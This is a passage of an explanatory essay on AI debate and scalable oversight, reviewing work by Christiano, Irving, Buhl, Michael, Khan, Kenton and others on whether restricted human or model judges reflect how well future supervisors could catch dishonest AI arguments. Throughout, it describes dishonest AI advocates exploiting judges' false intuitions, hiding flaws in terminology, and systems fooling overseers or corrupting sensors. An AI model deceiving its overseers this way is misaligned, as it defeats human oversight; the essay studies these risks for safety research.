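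Christiano considers two objections. The first is that the AI might know about the machines but predict only a few weeks ahead, while people would need decades to discover that they disliked the result. Christiano replies that an AI that uses the machines to cause trouble, or that could prevent such trouble, must be doing some abstract reasoning about their long-term effects. People need honest answers from that reasoning, and they can ask about the effects without mentioning the machines. The second is that computers built from the machines might do this reasoning instead of the AI. Christiano replies that the AI must then either understand in general terms why those computers will produce certain effects or simulate what they compute. He thinks people could obtain the knowledge in both cases, although extracting it might be difficult for other reasons.

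On this view, a judge who has ordinary concepts such as safety and control, but does not know what will happen, is a reasonable model of a future supervisor, because an honest AI can supply the missing information in terms the judge understands.

Corrupted sensors directly threaten this argument, because people usually learn about consequences through instruments. In the example of the diamond in the vault, Christiano and colleagues consider adding cameras that watch one another, but do not want to rely on them against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the AI honestly answers no, the owners can reject the plan without learning any physics. The question uses only familiar concepts, but the method depends on an honest answer, and Christiano and colleagues present training an AI to give one as an open problem.

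**Late consequences** are harder to deal with. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable physics argument. People can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do. Approving it is reasonable if a bad design would only waste money. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that decisions about AI safety often lack such harmless feedback. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the mistake.

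Christiano and colleagues propose handling distant outcomes through a chain of short-term judgments. The AI describes many possible versions of a person's near future, and the person chooses which future self to trust with the next decision. This choice can rest on simple things, such as whether that future self has had enough to eat. The AI then predicts which later self the chosen one would trust, and so on, until it reaches a self who may understand far more than the person does today. It takes the action that this last self would favor. The proposal assumes that people can stay safe and fairly happy while the AI carries out complicated plans, and that they reason sensibly at each stage. Small errors could accumulate along the chain, although Christiano and colleagues note that people run the same risk in everyday life whenever their choices affect who they become.

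Someone could also manipulate the chain without doing anything that looks wrong at any stage. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer shows a person a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The form of questioning that the researchers study cannot distinguish random influences from a clever plan that the person does not understand. They suggest comparing many advertisements that the person would have considered equally harmless. If only one leads to a love of paperclips, the AI should distrust that result, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement works.

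Christiano and colleagues also describe a case where this comparison gives the wrong answer. Suppose slight changes to the air people breathe would slowly drive them mad, with no early symptoms. Most possible mixtures of gases would do this, so staying sane would look suspicious under the comparison. To avoid this error, they would favor conditions similar to those in which humans evolved. Nobody would have to know why the air matters, but the AI would need to recognize which changes in the environment are risky.

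The argument from consequences supports the hope that people can stay safe more than it supports using restricted judges to measure recognition accuracy. An owner who rejects a plan because the diamond will disappear has not evaluated the physics behind it. Some questions, such as whether a new mathematical proof is correct, may have no familiar consequence that would settle them.

### Reducing a debate to one step

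Irving and colleagues show how a debate between two advocates can settle a question that the judge could not answer alone, such as how many primes there are in a large range. The same procedure works on a small range. Suppose one advocate, Alice, claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and says there are 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The other advocate, Bob, points to the upper half, which really has 10. Alice has to divide that half again, and Bob again points to the part where her count is wrong. After seven divisions they disagree about a single number, for example 95. The judge sees that 95 is 5 times 19 and rules against Alice.

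If the range contains 2ⁿ numbers, the advocates need to divide it only n times. A judge could therefore settle a dispute about the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 divisions by checking that each pair of counts adds up and testing one number at the end. The judge never sees most of the evidence and does not need to know how anyone counted the primes.

To describe what debate could achieve in general, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. They compare three situations:

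- H(q): the judge answers alone.
- ∃x H(q, x): a single advocate can find an argument x that convinces the judge.
- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): Alice can find an argument x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob gives.

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all." If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect advocates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy for human debate and infer that, above some threshold of judging ability, the advocates' abilities are practically the only limit on what debate can achieve. If judges who can't see a text and judges who face unfamiliar ideas are both above that threshold, the difference between them may not matter much.

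Later work made the theory more practical. In the 2018 proof, the honest advocate may simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents procedures in which the honest advocate needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge has to read. Suppose that a circuit of s simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs, which takes at most

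log₂(s) + 3 bits.

For a circuit of about a million gates, this is 23 bits. But the judge must already know what each kind of gate does. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only if both inputs are 1. Someone who had never learned this rule could read all 23 bits and still not know whether Alice or Bob was right. The proof shows how to reduce the information a judge needs, but it assumes the judge has the concepts for the last check.

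A disputed step can contain an unfamiliar concept and still be easy to check. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The advocates agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor," that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who does not know what these functors are can still see that the conclusion follows.

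Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether an advocate could hide a flaw in a statement that only looks logical. An advocate might do this with the word "unique". Mathematicians call left adjoints unique even if there are several, as long as they all have the same structure. A judge who took the word in its everyday sense might approve a later step that requires exactly one.

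Advocates may also be able to translate an unfamiliar concept into familiar observations. An advocate could explain to the judge who has never heard of drug resistance that germs that turn the test strip blue keep growing in a dish containing the drug. This works when someone can state the connection in familiar terms. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand. A judge can follow such an argument if the advocates can turn the concepts into mechanical rules, but people often reason with concepts they cannot formalize.

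Some arguments can't be settled by any single step. The counts of primes in two halves of a range add up, but pieces of evidence can overlap. Suppose that each of two safety tests misses a dangerous AI 10% of the time. Both miss it 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Advocates might agree on the result of each test and disagree only about how much the tests overlap, and dividing the evidence further would not settle that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which Irving co-wrote, concludes that existing forms of debate have no good solution to this problem.

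Hidden-text experiments have hardly tested whether advocates can reduce a long argument to one step. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that most debate experiments have used simple procedures that split the argument only a few times, if at all.

### What the debate safety case assumes about judges

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe how a developer might argue that an AI trained through debate is safe. Such an argument is called a safety case: it sets out step by step, with evidence, why people can safely use a system for a given purpose. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company, on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. They assume that the AI is not extremely superhuman. The developer has to show that learning by debating its answers makes the AI honest most of the time.

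Nobody can check all of the AI's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M. M works out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a human judge, or a model that imitates one, to decide at the end of every line of argument. M would take far too much work to carry out. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true.

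M can give true answers only if the judges at the ends of the lines are reliable. Buhl and colleagues call this the assumption of good human input, which requires judges to reward correct answers often enough on the questions they receive. Irving and colleagues rely on a similar hope, that it is harder to lie to a judge than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

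Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by judges to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. A missing concept is likely to cause systematic errors. If 11 judges vote on a step and each is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. But if all 11 lack the concept that the step depends on, and the wrong answer looks better without it, they will tend to make the same mistake, and adding more judges will not help.

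To measure systematic errors, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, for example in mathematics. They warn that the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can verify the answers, and they say it is unclear how low the error rate has to be. They also doubt that every truth can be defended step by step. Researchers may know which experiments are promising only because they have seen many succeed and fail, and an AI with similar experience might be unable to turn it into an argument.

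Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing judges more carefully and letting advocates block claims that people are likely to be systematically wrong about. If blocking worked for missing concepts, a debate that depended on a concept the judge lacks might end without an answer. Irving and colleagues consider this acceptable, while a successful lie could be disastrous. But the advocates would have to recognize which concepts the judge lacks, and debate would be little use for questions that depend on those concepts.

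## The case that restricted judges look too good at recognizing correct arguments

A developer who relies on debate needs to know how often judges will be wrong because they lack a concept. Experiments with restricted judges may not reveal this, because the judges in them rarely lack one. The argument that such experiments overstate recognition accuracy has four premises:

1. Hiding text, cutting time or withholding facts gives a judge less to work with but leaves the judge's understanding whole.
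2. Researchers keep only the questions that people without the restriction answer correctly, so ordinary understanding is enough for every question.
3. Verified quotations give the judge something that is both true and easy to interpret. An argument that uses an unfamiliar concept may offer nothing similar.
4. Some questions about advanced AI will depend on concepts people lack, and people will recognize correct arguments less often on those questions.

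If all four premises are true, measured recognition accuracy is closer to an upper bound on what future supervisors will achieve than to an estimate of it. Some of the premises are less certain than others.

### Hiding a text leaves understanding whole

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately govern people, and gives two reasons why they might be unable to assess its decisions. Its reasoning could be opaque, meaning that people have no way to inspect it, or incomprehensible, meaning that they could inspect every step and still not follow it. COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque but not incomprehensible. It is a simple statistical model, but its developer claimed trade secret protection, so the courts that used its scores could not see how it worked.

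A hidden story is opaque in the same way, since the judge would understand it after reading it. More access would also remove the difficulty created by a time limit. Rost considers even a 200-page court opinion comprehensible, because a diligent reader could work through it.

Rost expects that people will usually be unable to understand a superintelligent system's reasoning. Its advantage would come from thinking that people cannot do, so it would lose that advantage if it had to reason only in ways they can follow. People might still be able to recognize its correct answers, because finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. For example, a user who does not understand how a computer factored a large number can still check the result by multiplying the factors.

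Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make a broader objection in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They point out that earlier debate experiments limited the judge "artificially" by showing it only short quotations from a text. They expect superhuman AI eventually to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning and in creativity, as well as in factual knowledge, so they conclude that judges in experiments should ideally be weaker than advocates in several kinds of ability. They therefore used weaker language models to judge stronger ones, and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which judges and advocates see the same material.

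The objection by Kenton and colleagues supports the premise that hiding text from a judge leaves its abilities intact. But their use of weaker models as judges does not isolate missing concepts either, because a weaker model's score does not show whether weak reasoning or a missing concept caused its mistakes.

The mistakes that judges make in hidden-text experiments also support the premise. Michael and colleagues read the roughly two dozen debates between human advocates that ended in a wrong verdict, and tagged each with one or more causes. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument by the honest advocate, and in 17% the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question. Only one debate (4%) was hard to follow even for an attentive judge. None of the categories describes a judge who lacked a concept. The researchers were not looking for such cases and might have counted one as inattentiveness,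 but debates about stories written for a general audience are unlikely to include many.

### Researchers choose questions that people can answer

The hidden-text experiments used only QuALITY questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Researchers need answers this certain to score a judge. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people cannot reliably establish the truth about the work of a system smarter than they are. Experimenters therefore have to use questions that people can still settle, which are the questions least likely to require a concept that people lack.

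A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong such a filter can be. Suppose that ordinary readers lack the deciding concept for 20% of a large pool of questions with four options. They guess on these questions and are right 25% of the time. On the others they are right 95% of the time. If three readers answer independently, all three will be right on about 86% of the questions they have the concepts for and 1.6% of the rest. If the researchers then keep only the questions that all three got right, the share that requires a missing concept falls from 20% to less than 0.5%. With five readers it falls to about 0.03%.

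QuALITY probably contained few such questions to begin with, because its writers wrote for ordinary readers. But the same filter would remove unfamiliar concepts from almost any collection of questions, even one assembled to study those concepts.

Because of the filter, someone who reads the whole story can usually, but not always, recognize the official answer. A judge who reads only a debate may not. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the advocates rated 10% of the official answers as debatable and another 3% as more or less wrong. The researchers estimated from these ratings that even an ideal judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. Still, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, which suggests that few of the questions were too hard for an attentive person.

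The premise is weaker for experiments that use specialist questions, such as those by Bowman and colleagues and by Recchia and colleagues. Experts supplied the official answers, so some restricted judges may have lacked the concepts needed to recognize them, although nobody recorded how often. But these experiments still select for questions whose concepts are known to some people, if not to the judge. Those people have usually named the concepts, written textbooks about them and taught them to beginners. An advocate can draw on all of that work, but would have to start from nothing with a concept that no human has.

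Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed a related limit in comments on a draft of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the post that proposed sandwiching. He asked how people could avoid being fooled when they use a system that is better than they are at finding inputs, since some inputs fool people. Researchers could look for a method that protects people who are easy to fool while the system is still too weak to fool people who are harder to fool. The second group could then check whether the method had worked.

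Under Yudkowsky's conditions for this test, researchers must not repeat it too many times or use too capable a system, and the system must not expect anyone to check its answers. Repetition matters because a bad method can pass by luck. If each bad method has a 5% chance of passing, researchers who try 20 of them have a 64% chance of approving at least one.

This kind of test may represent missing concepts better than a hidden text does, because having a concept that others lack sometimes makes people hard to fool. But the test requires someone the system fails to fool, so it cannot show how the easily fooled group would do against a system that fools everyone.

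### Quotations give the judge a foothold

In a hidden-text experiment, software confirms that a quotation appears in the story, and the judge can usually tell how it bears on the question because it is in ordinary English. Evidence about an unfamiliar concept may be just as reliable but harder to interpret. For example, a judge who has never heard of drug resistance can be certain that a test strip turned blue without knowing what that result means.

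Judges can also question the advocates and hear each one criticize the other. Rost's account of public institutions suggests why these aids might all fail at once. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its officials, and governments can replace them. These checks can make up for one another only while the people applying them can evaluate the bank's performance. Otherwise, all the checks weaken together. Similarly, a judge puzzled by a quotation from a story can ask what it means, but a judge who lacks the necessary concept may find the explanation and the opponent's rebuttal as puzzling as the evidence.

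But quotations do not fully explain why debate works. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, advocates quoted more new text per round in human consultancies than in human debates (an average of 402 characters compared with 362), but judges were less accurate in consultancies. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an informed opponent had the chance to refute it and did not.

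A judge could use that signal without understanding the claim. If two advocates disagree about almost everything but both accept a measurement, the measurement is probably correct. The signal helps less with the decisive step, because the dishonest advocate has a strong reason to dispute it. If the honest advocate says that the blue strip predicts failure and the dishonest one denies it, the judge needs another way to choose between them.

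The premise about quotations is true of the experiments so far, but future debates could offer other kinds of evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that advocates arguing about software could run the program, and that advocates arguing about open scientific questions could propose experiments for the judge to perform. A judge can see that a program crashes without understanding why. How much such evidence helps will depend on whether the disputed question has a result the judge can see.

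### The owner and the lawyer

The remaining premise is that people will do worse when they lack the concepts. In the discussion of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, one commenter defended a similar view with the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but does not know the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Sandwiching would require them to produce a contract as good as one written by a business owner who is also an expert in contract law.

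The commenter thought people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Other examples were a product designer who cannot code and has to rely on an engineer, and a customer who relies on a well-meaning mortgage salesman. The commenter put an 80% probability on the claim that solving the sandwiching problem in a way that works across subjects would require a major conceptual advance.

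The comparison is useful because the owner can read the whole contract and still miss something important. For example, many contracts say that "time is of the essence." An owner might take this as a reminder to be prompt, but it can allow the other party to cancel the contract over a short delay. Rereading the contract would not reveal this to an owner who does not know that the phrase has a legal meaning.

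The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about recognition accuracy. A contract may turn out badly because the lawyer misunderstood the owner's business, rather than because the owner could not judge the draft. The owner also has only one lawyer. A debate would add a second to attack the draft, and that lawyer would probably mention the clause about delays. Finally, the claim that experts do much better is based on the commenter's experience, not measurement.

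Another commenter replied that checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. A model could hardly propose a room-temperature superconductor that looks good to people but does not work, because they can test it. The commenter worried more about biology, and most about questions concerning society. So the disagreement is partly about which questions matter. A flaw in a contract, unlike one in a material, may stay hidden for years until a dispute reveals it.

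The critic of sandwiching also mentioned a person who asks an AI to design a fusion power generator and does not think to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. This person lacks information or attention rather than a concept, since everyone knows what a bomb is. An opposing advocate could expose the problem in one sentence. The example shows that people may ask the wrong questions, but it supports the premise about missing concepts less well than the contract example does.

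Some participants in the discussion hoped that a business owner given a year to study the relevant law would do as well as the expert, and that a very large team of copies of the owner, each thinking briefly, might match this with fewer resources. The critic saw no reason to expect this. Like reviewers who each learn a thousandth of a theory, the copies could divide up the contract and still miss the clause about delays if none of them knew that it had a legal meaning.

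Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to cases like these. They say it is unclear whether debate would work as well with larger gaps in knowledge or with differences in skill at reasoning and persuasion. Like Buhl and colleagues, they doubt that advocates can always defend knowledge that comes from long experience. In the debates Michael and colleagues ran, advocates settled questions by revealing an average of 3.5% of the story, but a similarly small fraction of a specialist's experience may not be enough.

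### How large the overstatement could be

The size of the problem depends on how often judges lack the necessary concept and on what happens when they do. Let u be the share of questions whose decisive step the judge can follow, r the judge's accuracy on those questions, and g the accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is

accuracy = u · r + (1 − u) · g

Judges in the human debates run by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time. If they could follow the decisive step of every debate, then u = 1 and r = 0.84. The table shows how accurate the same judges would be, in percent, if they met questions they could not follow. The values of u and g are illustrative.

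| Share of questions the judge can follow (u) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.8 | 73 | 77 | 81 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 70 | 78 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 60 | 74 |

With g = 0.5, the judge guesses whenever it cannot follow the decisive step, so a judge that can follow only 30% of the questions scores 60% instead of 84%. With g = 0.3, the false side is more persuasive to a judge that cannot follow the step. The same judge then scores 46%, and it would have to follow at least 37% of the questions to do better than chance.

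The experiment overstates accuracy by (1 − u)(r − g). The overstatement is zero if judges can follow every argument (u = 1) or if they are equally accurate when they can't (r = g). Critics of restricted judges therefore have to show that u will be well below 1 and g well below r.

One reason to expect g to be low is that a dishonest advocate can choose the claim that sounds best to someone without the concept. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the dishonest advocate had exploited a false intuition of the judge's, even though these judges had the concepts they needed. They also warn that their human advocates may not have discovered the most effective dishonest strategies, which stronger advocates might find.

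But judges can also pick the right side without following its argument. The judges usually decided strongly against an advocate they had caught in an obvious lie, though the researchers had not told them to penalize lies heavily. A judge who doesn't understand the central claim could do the same after catching a lie about something simpler. As in Bowman's experiment, the judges also saw the correct answer every time, so they could have learned what to distrust. A value of g from this experiment might therefore be too high for settings without such feedback.

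An accuracy score cannot separate these possibilities. On questions with two possible answers, a judge who follows the argument 60% of the time and guesses otherwise scores about 80%. A judge who follows it only 30% of the time but is right on 70% of the remaining questions scores about the same, 79%. The second judge would be much easier to exploit, because an advocate could learn to imitate whatever signs of honesty the judge relies on. Experimenters would have to test separately whether judges understood the decisive step, for example by asking them to apply it to a new case.

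Low values of u would also do less harm if judges knew when they weren't following the argument. They could then decline to answer those questions, and their accuracy on the rest would stay at r. Michael and colleagues hope that judges will report uncertainty when an argument becomes too complex. But when judges in human debates gave an answer a probability of at least 95%, they were right only 88% of the time. Mistakes in the official answers may account for part of the difference. A missing concept could make overconfidence worse because the judge may not notice it's missing, like the owner who reads "time is of the essence" and thinks the meaning is obvious.

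### Why the bias could run the other way

A restriction can also make judges look worse than future supervisors would be. A judge with 90 seconds or five minutes has no time to learn anything difficult, but a developer could give a supervisor weeks to make an important decision. Michael and colleagues set no time limit but penalized extra rounds. In a third of the wrong verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. If another round had corrected all of these mistakes, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%.

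Better advocates might also raise r above its measured value. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest advocate had failed to present important evidence from the story. A stronger AI would be less likely to miss it, although a stronger dishonest AI would also be harder to refute.

Suppose more time and better advocates raised r to 0.95 for future judges, who guessed whenever they could not follow a question. Their overall accuracy would exceed 84% as long as they could follow more than 76% of the questions. A hidden-text experiment would then have been too pessimistic, even though only the future judges ever lacked a concept.

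Time may also increase u, because people use it to learn concepts. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggests training models to explain technical terms, summarize relevant papers and justify their actions in simpler terms connected to what supervisors already understand. If such help raised the share of questions that judges could follow from 30% to 80%, the accuracy of judges with r = 0.84 and g = 0.5 would rise from 60% to 77%. The post adds that a method should not depend on the researchers' own understanding of the subject in a way that would fail elsewhere. This condition is important for concepts that no human has, because no researcher could write or check the lesson.

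Measured accuracy is an upper bound only if the judge's time, the available help and the advocates' skill stay the same. An experiment that hides a text from the judge and allows five minutes makes judging too easy, because the judge still has all the concepts needed, but also too hard, because the judge has no time to study. These errors don't necessarily cancel out.

### Where the two views part

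People who trust restricted judges and people who think they look too good expect different results on three questions:

1. Does accuracy fall when the experimenter hides nothing and the questions are hard for some other reason? If judges succeed mainly because advocates bring them missing facts, debate should help much less once both sides have the same material. If debate also helps judges interpret what they see, much of the benefit should remain. Kenton and colleagues included GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, in one version with an article that explains the answer and another without it, which allows a direct comparison.

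2. Can people who lack a concept recognize a correct argument that uses it? This is the value of g. Critics expect it to be close to guessing, or lower when the false argument sounds better. Defenders can accept a low value if familiar consequences or simple checks settle most questions, because then few questions depend on g at all.

3. Can people learn the concept in time? If they can, a missing concept is mostly another cost of oversight, and a judge who is short of time is a reasonable model. If learning takes longer than the decision can wait, or if nobody can teach the concept, then u stays low however many reviewers a developer hires.

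## What judges scored with hidden text and with nothing hidden

Researchers have run debates both with a text hidden from the judge and with nothing hidden. Comparing the two helps show how much of debate's benefit comes from giving the judge missing facts. The judges were people in some experiments and language models in others.

How much debate seems to help depends on what researchers compare it with. A consultant who argues for a wrong answer can make judges less accurate than they would be with no advocate. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without making judges more accurate than they are alone. Judges' unaided score is the better baseline for testing whether arguments help people recognize the truth, but some studies compare debate mainly with consultancy.

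### Hurried readers with the story in front of them

In the first experiments on QuALITY with human judges, Parrish and colleagues let online workers open the whole story but gave them only 90 seconds. To separate the effect of evidence from the effect of argument, they showed workers the story alone, the story with excerpts chosen to support each answer, or the story with both excerpts and arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that was tempting by both of the researchers' measures. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The three versions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

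Workers typically answered after about a minute, with time to spare, and those who took longer were no more accurate, so time pressure does not fully explain their errors. In a survey of 91 workers, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them or given up on them, but neither group did better. Workers also slightly favored the answer with the longer argument, although length did not indicate which answer was correct.

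Perhaps the arguments failed because the advocates never answered each other. In the follow-up, Parrish and colleagues hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the 16 most accurate of 32 people in a trial run. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, a limit based on how long they had needed in the trial. They could abstain, and the payments at first made this worthwhile when they were less than 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%. The table gives the judges' final verdicts in percent.

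| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and excerpts (60% threshold) | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| With arguments and rebuttals (60% threshold) | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Story and excerpts (75% threshold) | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| With arguments and rebuttals (75% threshold) | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The arguments had no statistically significant effect at either threshold. Poor writing does not seem to explain this. When the researchers rated a sample, arguments and rebuttals on both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10, and the rebuttals for correct answers scored highest.

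The judges in both experiments had every concept that the stories required, but they lacked time, and some may have lacked the motivation to use the time they had. The arguments they were given included the case for the right side, yet brought them no closer to the accuracy of people who had read the whole story. Restricting a judge therefore doesn't always produce flattering results, and a restricted judge can do badly for reasons unrelated to concepts.

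Critics of restricted judges can still defend the narrower claim that the same people would have done even worse on questions that required a concept they lacked. Neither experiment tested this. The results also favor the critics in one respect, because the excerpts, which gave judges facts, helped them, but the arguments, which interpreted those facts, did not.

### Judges who had to rely on the advocates

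Judges who could not see the story gained much more. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in the two main hidden-text studies. The last column gives the expected score for a judge with the text.

| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates and judges | about 50 | 74 | 84 | about 92.5 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates and human judges | about 50 | 80 | 78 | about 92.5 |
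| Khan and colleagues, model advocates and human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 | at least 89 |
| Khan and colleagues, model advocates and judges | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

With human advocates, debate took judges about 80% of the way from guessing to the estimated ceiling, and consultancy took them about 56%. The judges lacked only the text, and they needed little of it. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the story, which is about 1,000 characters or one long paragraph, and the average consultancy revealed 5.8%.

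Consultancy worked less well because nobody was there to expose a dishonest consultant. When Michael and colleagues assigned a human consultant the wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Under the formula that penalized extra rounds, judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Stopping immediately at 50% scores −1, so by this measure the judges would have done better not to listen to a consultant at all.

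The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

GPT-4's results as an advocate in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. As a consultant, it was so bad at defending wrong answers that debate had little to add. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 also kept repeating quotations in its debates, and the repeats made up 35% of the quoted text.

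Khan and colleagues used stronger model advocates and chose the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments at each turn. Their 21 human judges came close to the 89% that readers with the full text had reached on the hard questions. Model judges became more accurate when the researchers made both debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they did the same for consultants, who had no opponent.

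The facts in the quotations may have mattered more than the reasoning around them. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan's experiments, model judges were helped more by verified quotations alone than by quotations combined with arguments. Readers under time pressure showed the same pattern with excerpts in 2022.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with single consultancy and with double consultancy, in which the judge reads two separate consultancies, one for each answer. The comparison can be used to measure how much the exchange between advocates contributes.

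| Judge accuracy (%) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Double consultancy | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 percentage points on both sets of questions. Hearing the other side accounted for 8.7 of those points on the easier questions and 5.3 on the harder ones, so the advocates' responses to each other could have contributed at most the rest. Like the results on quotations, this suggests that judges in hidden-text experiments benefit largely from receiving the relevant facts from both sides.

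### Early attempts with nothing hidden

Khan's team first tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the advocates, but these did not make a model judge more accurate than it was when it answered directly. Valentine, one of the paper's co-authors, later explained that judges weaker than GPT-4 had gained little from debate. When GPT-4 was both judge and advocate, the transcript seemed to distract it from questions it could already answer. On questions it could not answer, it also could not argue well for the correct side.

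Valentine did not think these failures were strong evidence against debate, because the team had tried for only a few weeks and had not trained any models. A better test would use much stronger advocates, a weaker judge and tasks on which their abilities differed greatly. Valentine would become less optimistic about debate if it did not help a GPT-4 judge when a future GPT-5 was arguing.

Kenton and colleagues compared hidden and visible information across nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides and also served as a judge, as did three weaker models. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

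| What the judge could see | Tasks | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| The question, but not the advocates' article | Stories (QuALITY), encyclopedia articles (BoolQ), science questions with an expert's explanation (GPQA) | Better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Everything, in text | Exam questions (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), formal logic (PrOntoQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (GPQA) | Better for GPT-3.5, no reliable difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
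| Everything, including images | College-level questions (MMMU) | No reliable difference |

In the first group, the judges lacked text. In the other two, they lacked skill or background knowledge, except when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself. Debate beat consultancy in all three groups, but with nothing hidden it gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, as critics of hidden-text experiments would predict. However, the models are long out of date, and the judges had no special training in judging debates. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the judges mostly to answer questions directly.

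Stronger advocates made the judge more accurate on the tasks with a hidden article, but they made little difference on the text tasks where nothing was hidden. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge depends more on what the advocates say when it has no other way to get the facts.

GPQA appears both with and without a hidden article, so it might seem to offer the cleanest comparison. Its graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics are difficult even for well-educated people from other fields.

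However, the judge starts with only the question and the two options in both versions of GPQA. In one version, the advocates can also quote an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the task much simpler. A judge who does better in that version could be benefiting from the quotations, from an honest advocate who now knows why the answer is correct, or from both. The researchers also tested statistical significance for each group of tasks rather than for the two versions of GPQA, so comparing the two versions does not establish how much of debate's benefit comes from facts.

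The judges were also tested with the articles in front of them. Across the three article tasks, every judge did best this way, including Gemma 7B, which had gained nothing from debate. Even a weak model could use the evidence better by reading it directly than through advocates. On GPQA, a judge given the explanation might pick the option it supports without following the reasoning, so the judge's score does not show that it understood the science.

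The formal logic task shows that a judge can have the facts and concepts it needs and still fail, so a low score with nothing hidden doesn't prove that a concept is missing. A question might state that Fae is a cat, add some rules about cats and other animals, and ask whether Fae is herbivorous. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on such questions that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest advocate had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

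### Critics whose claims the judge can check

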